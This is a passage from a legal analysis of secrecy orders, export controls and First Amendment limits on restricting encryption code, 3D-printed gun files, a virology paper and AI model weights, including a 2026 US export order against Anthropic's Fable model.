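The word counts are good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but weaker evidence that the orders were the cause, because the government was also classifying its own radar and weapons work and relaxed that secrecy at about the same time as it lifted the orders. Word counts also can't show what German or Japanese engineers had discovered for themselves. Inventors in 1943 also had more reason to obey than peacetime inventors do, because their country was at war and they could expect the orders to end when the war did.

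Gross also found that secrecy orders had substantial drawbacks. He compared firms' patenting before and after the war and found that firms with a high share of their wartime applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without a government research contract.

Other inventors also lost ideas they could have built on. Among patents from firms without such contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had stayed hidden much longer. At Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about a tenth of those from ordinary patents.

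These results support the idea that secrecy orders last because they fall mainly on people who can tolerate them. Firms with government contracts showed little lasting harm. The small firms that suffered most had less money for lawyers, and many responded by abandoning the field, which created no court record.

### Inventions that never reach the patent office

A secrecy order can only follow a patent application, and as Locke (2019) points out, only inventors who want an American patent have to disclose their inventions to the patent office. The law therefore doesn't restrain inventors who publish without applying. Inman said that if Davida had simply published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

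An inventor in the United States may publish an invention and apply for a patent up to a year later, but by then a secrecy order can't make the invention secret again. In most other countries, an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent. Inventors who want foreign patents therefore have a strong reason to file first, which lets officials see the invention before the public does.

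Companies can also keep an invention as a trade secret. During the Second World War the Navy developed a copper paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing speed. The Navy's patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of it and they would not work out the formula within a reasonable time, whereas a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". A private company could sell such a paint for years without filing anything, so officials would have no application to inspect. In 1945 officials feared that a peacetime law would lead inventors to hide their work in this way. Gross could not rule out that some firms patented less for this reason, though he thought it more likely that small firms had cut back on research.

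Independent inventors abroad are even harder to restrain. In 1987 the US patent office issued a secrecy order against Adi Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, who had applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing secret information. They were not Americans, had done the work in Israel, and had already lectured on it in several countries. The government soon withdrew the order.

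## Export licences for code, designs and scientific papers

Export law can cover far more people than a secrecy order, which binds only people who know about an invention in a patent application. Explaining a design to a foreigner or posting it on a website can count as exporting it. The US government used this broad definition to claim authority over cryptographers who had never applied for a patent.

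### How information becomes an export

Two American agencies license most exports of sensitive information. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and "technical data" about them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover civilian products with military uses. The EAR also cover related software and "technology", roughly the know-how needed to develop, make or use a product. Both sets of rules apply to privately generated information.

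BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending something out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind, called a deemed export, includes releases of source code (the program text a programmer writes) but not object code (the version a computer runs).

According to *Deemed Export*, a guide from SLAC, a national laboratory in California, a conversation or a look at plans can be a release. A professor in Ohio who shows a controlled design to a visiting student from Brazil needs any licence she would need to send it to Brazil. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that only the student's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency counts under the EAR, whereas every country whose citizenship he has ever held counts under the ITAR.

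### Does publishing need a licence?

The main exception is for published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published* lists related exclusions for fundamental research, teaching in catalogue courses, and published patents not under a secrecy order.

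The exclusion for published material is circular. Once an engineer publishes a controlled design, she no longer needs a licence to send it abroad. But posting the design online makes it available abroad, and it is still controlled until she publishes it, so the exclusion doesn't settle whether she needs a licence to publish.

The Commerce Department has mostly favoured authors. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, quotes the department's rules at the time as excluding information that was "already published or will be published". Under the department's official questions and answers (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*), scientists could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence because the planned publication would make the results public. They might need one if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.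 BIS rewrote the rule in 2016 and dropped the words about future publication, but the exclusion still covers manuscripts that authors submit in the hope of publication.

The State Department has been less consistent. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its members might need licences to publish papers on cryptography. The following year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring such licences for privately developed ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1984 the State Department removed from its rules an explicit requirement to get approval before publication. In June 2015 it proposed a rule that would have required approval again, but never adopted it.

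### The *Freedman* safeguards

American courts judge a requirement to get a licence before publishing largely by *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set conditions for film licensing that secrecy orders also fail to meet. A censor who wants to stop a film must go to court and prove the case there, and can hold the film back only briefly before a judge decides.

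Ordinary export licensing falls well short of this. The exporter has to apply, difficult cases can take a long time, and Congress has largely kept judges from reviewing the decisions. That may be tolerable for a company selling machine tools, but a scientist who wants to publish a paper could wait indefinitely without a judge ever reviewing the delay.

### Three cryptographers

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included many pages of source code. Officials said he could, because the book was in the public domain. They then ruled that a floppy disk containing the same code was a munition.

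A federal judge in Washington ruled against Karn in 1996. He held that courts could not review the classification, and that the rule did not violate the First Amendment because the government was regulating what the code could do rather than the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the government moved most encryption software from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. No appellate court ruled on the free-speech question in the case.

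Daniel Bernstein's challenge got further. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. In *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) held for a 2–1 majority of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals that the rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion", and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. She based the procedural ruling on *Freedman*.

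Fletcher based her reasoning on cryptographers' practice of writing source code for one another to state a method precisely and let others test it. She expressed no view on object code. The dissenting judge, Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, even if professors sometimes used it to explain their work.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written for a course on computers and the law. He also worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley 209 F.3d 481 (6th Cir. 2000)*. The Sixth Circuit recounted in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but said the electronic version would need one if it contained controlled software.

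The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But it also said judges should take account of what code does, by applying intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government must show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts speech no more than necessary. This is much easier for the government to meet than Justice Stewart's standard in the Pentagon Papers case.

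The distinction between paper and disk was the weakest part of the government's position. A foreign intelligence service would type in a long program by hand, even if officials could argue that most people would not bother. In 1997, volunteers showed that hobbyists would go to similar trouble. They legally took printed books containing the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, out of the United States, then scanned the pages in Europe and rebuilt the program.

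### How the encryption controls ended

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department began allowing people to post encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. In April the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. Bernstein's case also went back, and a judge dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining restrictions against him.

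*Bernstein* therefore has no force as precedent. *Junger* is still binding precedent in four states on whether source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid. The government gave up the restriction before it could lose a final ruling, as it had with Davida's secrecy order. It did so partly because of the lawsuits and partly because American software companies were complaining that the rules made them lose sales to foreign competitors.

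Some limits still apply to published encryption software. Since 2021, though, an author who posts source code has had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, such as a previously unpublished algorithm. The author can give this notice by email and doesn't have to wait for an answer.

### Code that breaks a lock

A case about DVDs gave the government a better argument than it had used against the cryptographers. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted films on DVD. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans offering tools to break copy protection. A judge ordered him to remove the program and stop linking to copies elsewhere.

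In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the order. It accepted that code can be speech if it conveys information to someone who understands it. But Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, not the information it gave programmers, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and found the law justified.

This reasoning could support restricting other working code, whoever wrote it, but it is less useful for restricting a written explanation of how a program works. The distinction fails in practice when an explanation is so exact that a reader can turn it straight into code. The order bound Corley, but other people kept copying DeCSS on the internet.

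### Printable guns

The Liberator is a single-shot pistol made from 3D-printed plastic parts and a metal firing pin. Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas company Defense Distributed, posted the design files in May 2013. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020), written by one of the company's lawyers, observes that no federal law expressly prohibited this. The State Department relied instead on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), arguing that the files were technical data that any foreigner could download.

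| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 May 2013 | Wilson posts the Liberator files. |
| 8 May 2013 | The State Department demands their removal, and he complies. |
| May 2015 | Defense Distributed sues the department. |
| September 2016 | The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals refuses to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit. |
| June 2018 | The department settles and agrees to let the company publish. |
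| July 2018 | The company posts files again for a few days, until a judge in Seattle blocks the settlement. |
| November 2018 | New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state. |
| January 2020 | The federal government moves these files to the Commerce Department's rules. |
| February 2026 | The Third Circuit Court of Appeals rejects a challenge to the New Jersey law. |

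By the time Wilson took the files down in 2013, people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. Blackman wrote in 2020 that they were still easy to find online. The restriction stopped the original publisher from posting freely for years, but people had first been able to download the files without restriction for three days, which was long enough for them to spread permanently.

The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that the company could publish later if it won, but files posted during the lawsuit would stay online even if the government won. Judge Warren had made much the same comparison in the *Progressive* case. It was less convincing here because the Liberator files were already circulating, though it was stronger for the other designs the company wanted to post.

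The 2018 settlement failed because state governments objected. Over five days, Blackman argued against emergency injunctions in four courts and won in three, but the fourth court stopped publication everywhere. The states therefore kept the restriction in force even though a federal agency no longer wanted it.

When the Commerce Department took over, it added an exception to the rule on published material. Files on the internet remain controlled if they are "ready for insertion" into a printer or machine tool that can make a gun or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. A history of the Liberator is therefore free to publish, and so, in principle, is a drawing that someone would have to convert first. Controlling only the files that a machine can use without much further human work makes sense if the danger comes from unskilled users, since a skilled gunsmith could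 do the conversion.

### The Third Circuit's ruling

New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, before the state passed its law. The company removed its files and sold them by post on memory sticks and cards until the law took effect that November. It resumed online distribution in 2020, but now screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

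The company argued that the New Jersey law violated the First Amendment. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints the opinion in which Judge Krause rejected the claim. She accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code but held that coverage "cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional". A court has to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
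- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine;
- what purpose it serves; and
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. She thought some code was more like an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a technical product even though it conveys information. She noted that nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank, even though doing so may be an excellent way of teaching someone else how.

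The Third Circuit held that Defense Distributed had not explained its gun files well enough for a court to tell whether the First Amendment protects them. The complaint listed file types without saying which of them the law covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The company had declined a lower court's offer to let it add this information.

The company argues that courts should first accept that code which informs people is speech, and only then ask whether its function justifies a restriction. The order matters because officials can require a licence on almost any terms unless the First Amendment covers the file. If it does, the state must justify its law, and any licensing scheme may need the *Freedman* safeguards.

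Krause's concern about treating all code as speech is reasonable, since a ransomware author could then demand that the government justify the law against ransomware. But the government would easily win that case under the test used in *Corley*. Defense Distributed has the better argument where a law forbids people to publish files, as New Jersey's does. Krause's approach better suits a law about running software, such as a safety rule for car brakes. But it would heavily burden authors in new fields, who would have to explain unfamiliar technology in detail before a judge asked the state for its reasons. Lawyers are already having a similar argument over AI model weights.

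Blackman argues that a design file does nothing by itself because someone has to convert it into thin layers and choose the right printer settings. That argument may help show that drawings are speech when they take real skill to use. *Corley* suggests it won't help much if the person only has to press a few buttons, because the Second Circuit thought such brief human action did not make a program more like speech.

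Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear the case on 10 August 2026. Its petition also raises a disagreement between two appeals courts over whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas or New Jersey. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, according to the Supreme Court docket (*Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184). The Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

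The Court's request for a response suggests that at least one justice took some interest, but the Court turns down most petitions even after making such a request. If it took the case and sided with the company on free speech, lower courts would still have to decide whether New Jersey's law was justified.

### Ron Fouchier's flu paper

European governments have also used export law against a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, produced a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. He wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*. A US advisory board first recommended leaving out important details, then changed its mind in March 2012.

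The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to the United States. It relied on an EU regulation that controls certain viruses and the technology for producing them. Fouchier thought the demand amounted to censorship, but he applied under protest in April and soon received the licence. *Science* published the paper that June.

The EU regulation has exceptions for technology in the public domain and for basic scientific research. Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restrictions on further distribution, so the exception is circular in the same way as the American one. Basic research means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and not primarily for a specific practical aim. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exceptions. Neither version has a general equivalent of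 the American exclusion for research that scientists intend to publish.

Erasmus challenged the government's demand and lost in a Dutch district court in September 2013. The court read the exceptions narrowly because the regulation is meant to stop the spread of weapons. In its view, Fouchier had pursued a practical aim, making the virus transmissible through the air, and his new results were not yet public.

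That distinction is hard to apply to much of biology. Fouchier made the virus to learn which mutations let it spread, so the practical step was also the experiment. If changing an organism to see what happens is a practical aim, much experimental research on dangerous pathogens will need a licence. There is still a serious argument for the court's reading, since a method for making a virus more dangerous carries the same risk whatever the researcher's motive.

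In July 2015 an appeals court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The Dutch government therefore did not get a lasting precedent. The licence did not keep anything secret either, because officials approved publication. In practice, the government only made Fouchier ask permission, though a more cautious scientist at a smaller institution might have dropped the paper instead.

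The Dutch constitution lets people publish their thoughts in print without prior permission, but EU regulations take precedence over national law. A Dutch scientist who refused to apply for a licence could also invoke the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg court would examine the licence requirement closely as a prior restraint, but Article 10 of the Convention does not prescribe the procedure that *Freedman* requires.

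### Australia's offence of publishing

Australia avoids the circular argument by regulating publication directly. Its Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 uses an official list divided into military and dual-use technology. Anyone who publishes listed military technology without approval can go to prison for up to ten years. People can usually publish listed dual-use technology freely, but the defence minister may prohibit publication if it would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations.

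Parliament added these publication rules in 2015, after universities objected to a broader version. Researchers also don't need a permit to send dual-use papers to foreign reviewers before publication. The list excludes basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, with definitions much like the EU's.

Australia amended its law in 2024 to create a system similar to the American rules on deemed exports. A scientist there may need a permit to share listed technology with a foreign colleague in the next office. The law exempts citizens of some friendly countries and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

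The chemist in Adelaide who posts her nerve agent recipe online would be easier to convict under this Act than under the espionage law. Prosecutors would only have to show that the recipe was listed military technology and that she had no approval to publish it. The list includes chemical warfare agents and the technology for making them, so it probably covers her recipe even though no official has seen it.

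Australia's implied freedom of political communication would probably not protect a bare recipe, and no court there is known to have ruled on the publishing offence.

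## AI research and model weights under US law

Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because it had not explained what its gun files communicate, or to whom. An AI developer who wanted to publish a model over the government's objection might have to explain the same things about the model's weights, which people cannot read.

Suppose a graduate student in Oregon discovers a much cheaper way to train a large language model, an AI system that learns patterns from a huge body of text and produces text of its own. She describes the method in a paper and writes a training program of a few thousand lines. She runs the program for a month on rented computers, and it produces a file of model weights, the billions of numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. The paper, the program and the weights could each help someone build or use a dangerous model, but American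 courts would probably protect them to very different degrees.

| Item | Who can read it | Likely status | What the government would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | Any specialist | Speech | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm, to stop publication |
| Training code | Programmers and computers | Speech, though courts also consider what it does | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas |
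| Weights | In practice, only computers | Unsettled | Very little if they are not speech, and possibly a great deal if they are |

Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test a court could apply to restrictions on model weights, short of the rule on prior restraints. It requires a law to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

### The argument that weights are not speech

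In early 2024 a federal agency asked for comments on models whose weights anyone can download. A group of civil-liberties organisations and academics warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, and cited the rulings on encryption code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those rulings point the other way. He and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, extended the argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. It has four premises:

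1. Code counts as speech when people use it to express ideas to one another.
2. No person writes a model's weights.
3. No person can read them.
4. People use them mainly to make a computer do something.

If all four hold, a rule about weights regulates a tool.

The first premise is a fair reading of *Bernstein*, which protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain their methods. Rozenshtein supports the premise with an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who argues that a new padlock isn't speech even if the best way to explain it is to hand someone the lock.

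The second premise is true only of the numbers themselves. An automatic process sets them, but people choose the training text, and those who argue that weights are speech rely heavily on that choice.

The third premise could weaken over time. The three professors point out that a group of leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model. Researchers may get better at this, and software could make weights partly readable to people who can't interpret them today. Even then, most people who download weights would do so to run the model.

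For the fourth premise, Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. In fact, the court expressed no view on object code, so the comparison, though still a good one, leads to an open question rather than a precedent against protection.

All of these writers think there are limits on what the government can do with weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. He would also apply the First Amendment to someone who posts weights as a protest against AI regulation, though he thinks the government could still win. He and his co-authors say courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

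### The argument that weights are speech

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) begins by distinguishing instructions from data. The algorithms in an AI system are instructions, and courts have let governments restrict instructions for making drugs or evading tax. Weights are the data that the algorithms work on, and in a language model they represent a body of human speech that the developer has selected.

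The First Amendment also protects the selection of other people's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of such speech is expressive, and Paradis notes that this holds even when a company curates with algorithms. He gives the example of a model trained only on transcripts from the conservative channel Fox News, which would give very different answers from one trained on its liberal rival MSNBC. The Chinese government evidently agrees that models can carry a viewpoint, since its officials audit their training data and answers. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the free-market group TechFreedom, also cites editorial control, along with the public's right to receive information.

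Paradis answers the objection that model weights are unreadable numbers by observing that a compact disc is unreadable too. Nearly all electronic speech needs a machine to decode it. Speech also doesn't need a definite meaning to be protected, because the Supreme Court protects music without lyrics.

The comparison with recordings is the weakest step in his argument. Every player produces the music that the musician chose to put on the disc, but a model trained on text its developer chose can answer questions the developer never considered, sometimes in ways the developer would reject. Rozenshtein and his co-authors write that ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI, the company that makes it, disagrees.

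His point about selection is stronger, but it helps most against a law that targets a model's opinions. If Congress banned models trained on one party's speeches, a court should apply strict scrutiny whether or not anyone can read the weights. A law against publishing models that help people make biological weapons targets what the model enables people to do, and would apply equally whatever the model's politics.

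Mark and Scher reach the opposite result from Paradis on the student's code and weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects her training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss in readable text, but not her weights. Paradis would give the weights the strongest protection and most algorithms much less. He also limits his argument to language models and treats a protein-folding model like any other scientific data. A model that helped design toxins directly could therefore receive less protection than a chatbot that described them.

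The government might win even under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to use international law peacefully, and did not require proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on releasing models that help people make biological weapons. They are less sure about the risk that humans lose control of AI, which some judges may find too speculative.

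### Safeguards in a licensing law

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any law licensing them should still include First Amendment protections. Congress could add these protections before the courts settle the question.

The *Freedman* safeguards are an obvious choice, and Mark and Scher also list clear standards for granting or refusing a licence. If a court ruled that weights are speech, a licensing law with these safeguards would have a reasonable chance of surviving, whereas one modelled on ordinary export licensing would probably fail. If the court ruled that weights are not speech, the government would have lost little by including the safeguards, and developers would still be protected from arbitrary refusals.

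The safeguards might be unnecessary, because a licensing rule that doesn't depend on what people say doesn't need them. Mark and Scher think some safety tests would meet that condition. But examiners test a language model largely by reading what it writes, so a test that fails a model for explaining how to grow a pathogen looks like a rule about content.

The promise of a prompt decision would be the hardest to keep, because experts may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, and the government may not want to describe the most alarming results in open court. Delay also hurts the developer more than it hurts a paper's author, because competitors may release something better in the meantime.

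Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run such a scheme. They also worry that the usual federal rulemaking process is too slow for a technology that changes this quickly.

### Why papers would be hardest to restrict

Everyone in this debate agrees that the student's paper is speech. Even Rozenshtein, who denies that weights are protected, accepts that academic research and readable source code are. A law that classified AI research would therefore lead to the kind of order that the Supreme Court refused in the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher point out that stamping a paper "secret" would not by itself stop an author who refused to comply. The government would have to enforce the classification in court and meet Justice Stewart's test.

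A training method fits that test worse than Howard Morland's article did. To cause harm, someone would have to read the paper, collect data, pay for computers, train a model and then misuse it. Most people who used the method would be building something harmless, such as a program that summarises medical records. An H-bomb design has no comparable civilian use, yet Judge Warren still had trouble explaining how publication would cause immediate harm.

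The government also could not rely on the Atomic Energy Act, as it did against *The Progressive*, because the act's "born secret" rule covers only nuclear information. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it is hard to see how a drafter would separate dangerous training methods from the rest of computer science.

Silencing a researcher in Oregon would not stop one in Paris or Beijing from having the same idea. The government's best chance would be to ask a judge to block a single paper that posed an unusually specific danger, such as a tested method for removing a widely used model's safeguards. The government would need hard evidence about that paper, and an order blocking it would not support a general power to classify the field.

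Research inside companies might receive somewhat less protection than university research, according to Mark and Scher. But if a company keeps its best methods secret for commercial reasons, there is no publication for the government to stop.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The government first tried to restrict weights through export law. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and added model weights to the export control list. The rule did not cover open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this exclusion was practical, because nobody can contain published weights.

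Oddly, the exemption meant that a company might need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not once it had published them. The older exclusion for published material is circular in the same way, because publishing the material is what frees it from control. But the exemption spared the government a First Amendment dispute with people who publish models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the Commerce Department was not enforcing any control on model weights when it next tried to restrict a model.

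### The letter of 12 June 2026

The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The model is built on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable system for cybersecurity work. Fable had been available for three days, according to TechSpot, when a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company, without the public consultation that normally precedes a federal rule. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access to it, including its foreign employees in the United States. The term "foreign person" excluded lawful permanent residents but included companies incorporated abroad.

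Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. Knowing a customer's location would not have been enough, because the rule covered a French engineer in Chicago but not an American in Paris. Within hours the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the rule did not cover.

The government acted after a report that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the two sides disagree about almost everything else. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a serious weakness, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

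Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it gives an adversary something new and controlling it simply because it has a dangerous capability. Hoefer sees merit in the second approach, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. But the second approach could cover nearly every advanced model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. A court applying strict scrutiny would ask why one company's model needed a licence if its competitors' models posed the same danger.

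### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

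Section 744.22 is a poor basis for a rule covering all foreigners. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The letter did not explain why foreigners such as a Canadian paralegal posed a risk of military espionage.

Both provisions also require an export, and even a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user types a question and receives an answer. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user never sees the program that runs them.

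The Commerce Department's past positions support the view that this is not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power, but it is weak evidence of what the older law means, since Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

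The department could make three arguments in reply:

- **Copying by questioning.** A rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Remote access might therefore give away the technology indirectly. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.
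- **Dangerous answers.** If a model explained to a foreigner how to build a controlled cyberweapon, that answer might itself count as "technology". This is the department's best argument, but it supports a licence for particular answers. The June letter restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items the answers might help someone build.
- **Access to the weights.** A foreign employee who handles the weights directly probably does receive technology. That would justify restricting some of Anthropic's staff, including perhaps people it needed to fix the safeguards, but not ordinary customers.

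Under the regulations in force in June, remote use of a hosted model was probably not an export. The department could perhaps have defended a narrower order covering foreign employees and specified kinds of output.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software. This defence seems weaker, because the company had offered access to a service but had not published the software itself. According to the essay, it is also doubtful that the government could have used its sanctions powers instead. Those powers can cover cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

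The order also exposed a gap in the debate about weights. In 2024 Rozenshtein conceded that people might have a right to use a model, but thought this would seldom help anyone who wanted the weights, since most people use models over the internet. The June letter cut off that online access. An American lawyer who used Fable to draft an article could have objected that she had lost a tool for her own speech, without claiming that the weights themselves were speech. The government would have answered that its rule concerned foreigners and that Anthropic had chosen how to comply.

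### The withdrawal and the Legion suit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government in federal court in Washington. The San Jose start-up builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that each day without the model put its survival at greater risk. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and also invoked the protection for informational materials. The company wanted a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

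Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos. A second letter allowed Anthropic to give access to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos, according to thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, but Fable remained unavailable.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

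The restriction had lasted 18 days. No ruling in Legion's case is known. The judge could dismiss the case as moot, as the appeals court did with *The Progressive*, because the withdrawal removed the order Legion had asked the judge to vacate. Legion could reply that the department might send another letter, since it never conceded that it lacked the power. Legion would also have to overcome the limits that Congress has placed on judicial review of export decisions.

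The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. It did not test whether a government can recall published weights. If Anthropic had posted Fable for download on the day it launched, people would have had three days to copy the file before the order, the same amount of time they had to copy the Liberator's designs. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that export controls can still help only at the right chokepoints.

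### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June, before the government sent the June letter, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government on releasing advanced models. On the day the Mythos restriction eased, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to officials and, at their request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. A voluntary framework for review before release followed in August 2026 and became the subject of a lawsuit over government records.

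A voluntary arrangement is hard to challenge as a prior restraint because nobody has ordered anything. How voluntary it is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable, and sent the letter only when it declined. Other developers could reasonably conclude that the government was prepared to send them a similar letter if they refused.

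Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a binding system earlier that month. He wanted the government to be able to block models that independent testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Unlike the June letter, such a law would give a developer a standard to meet and a decision to appeal.

### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

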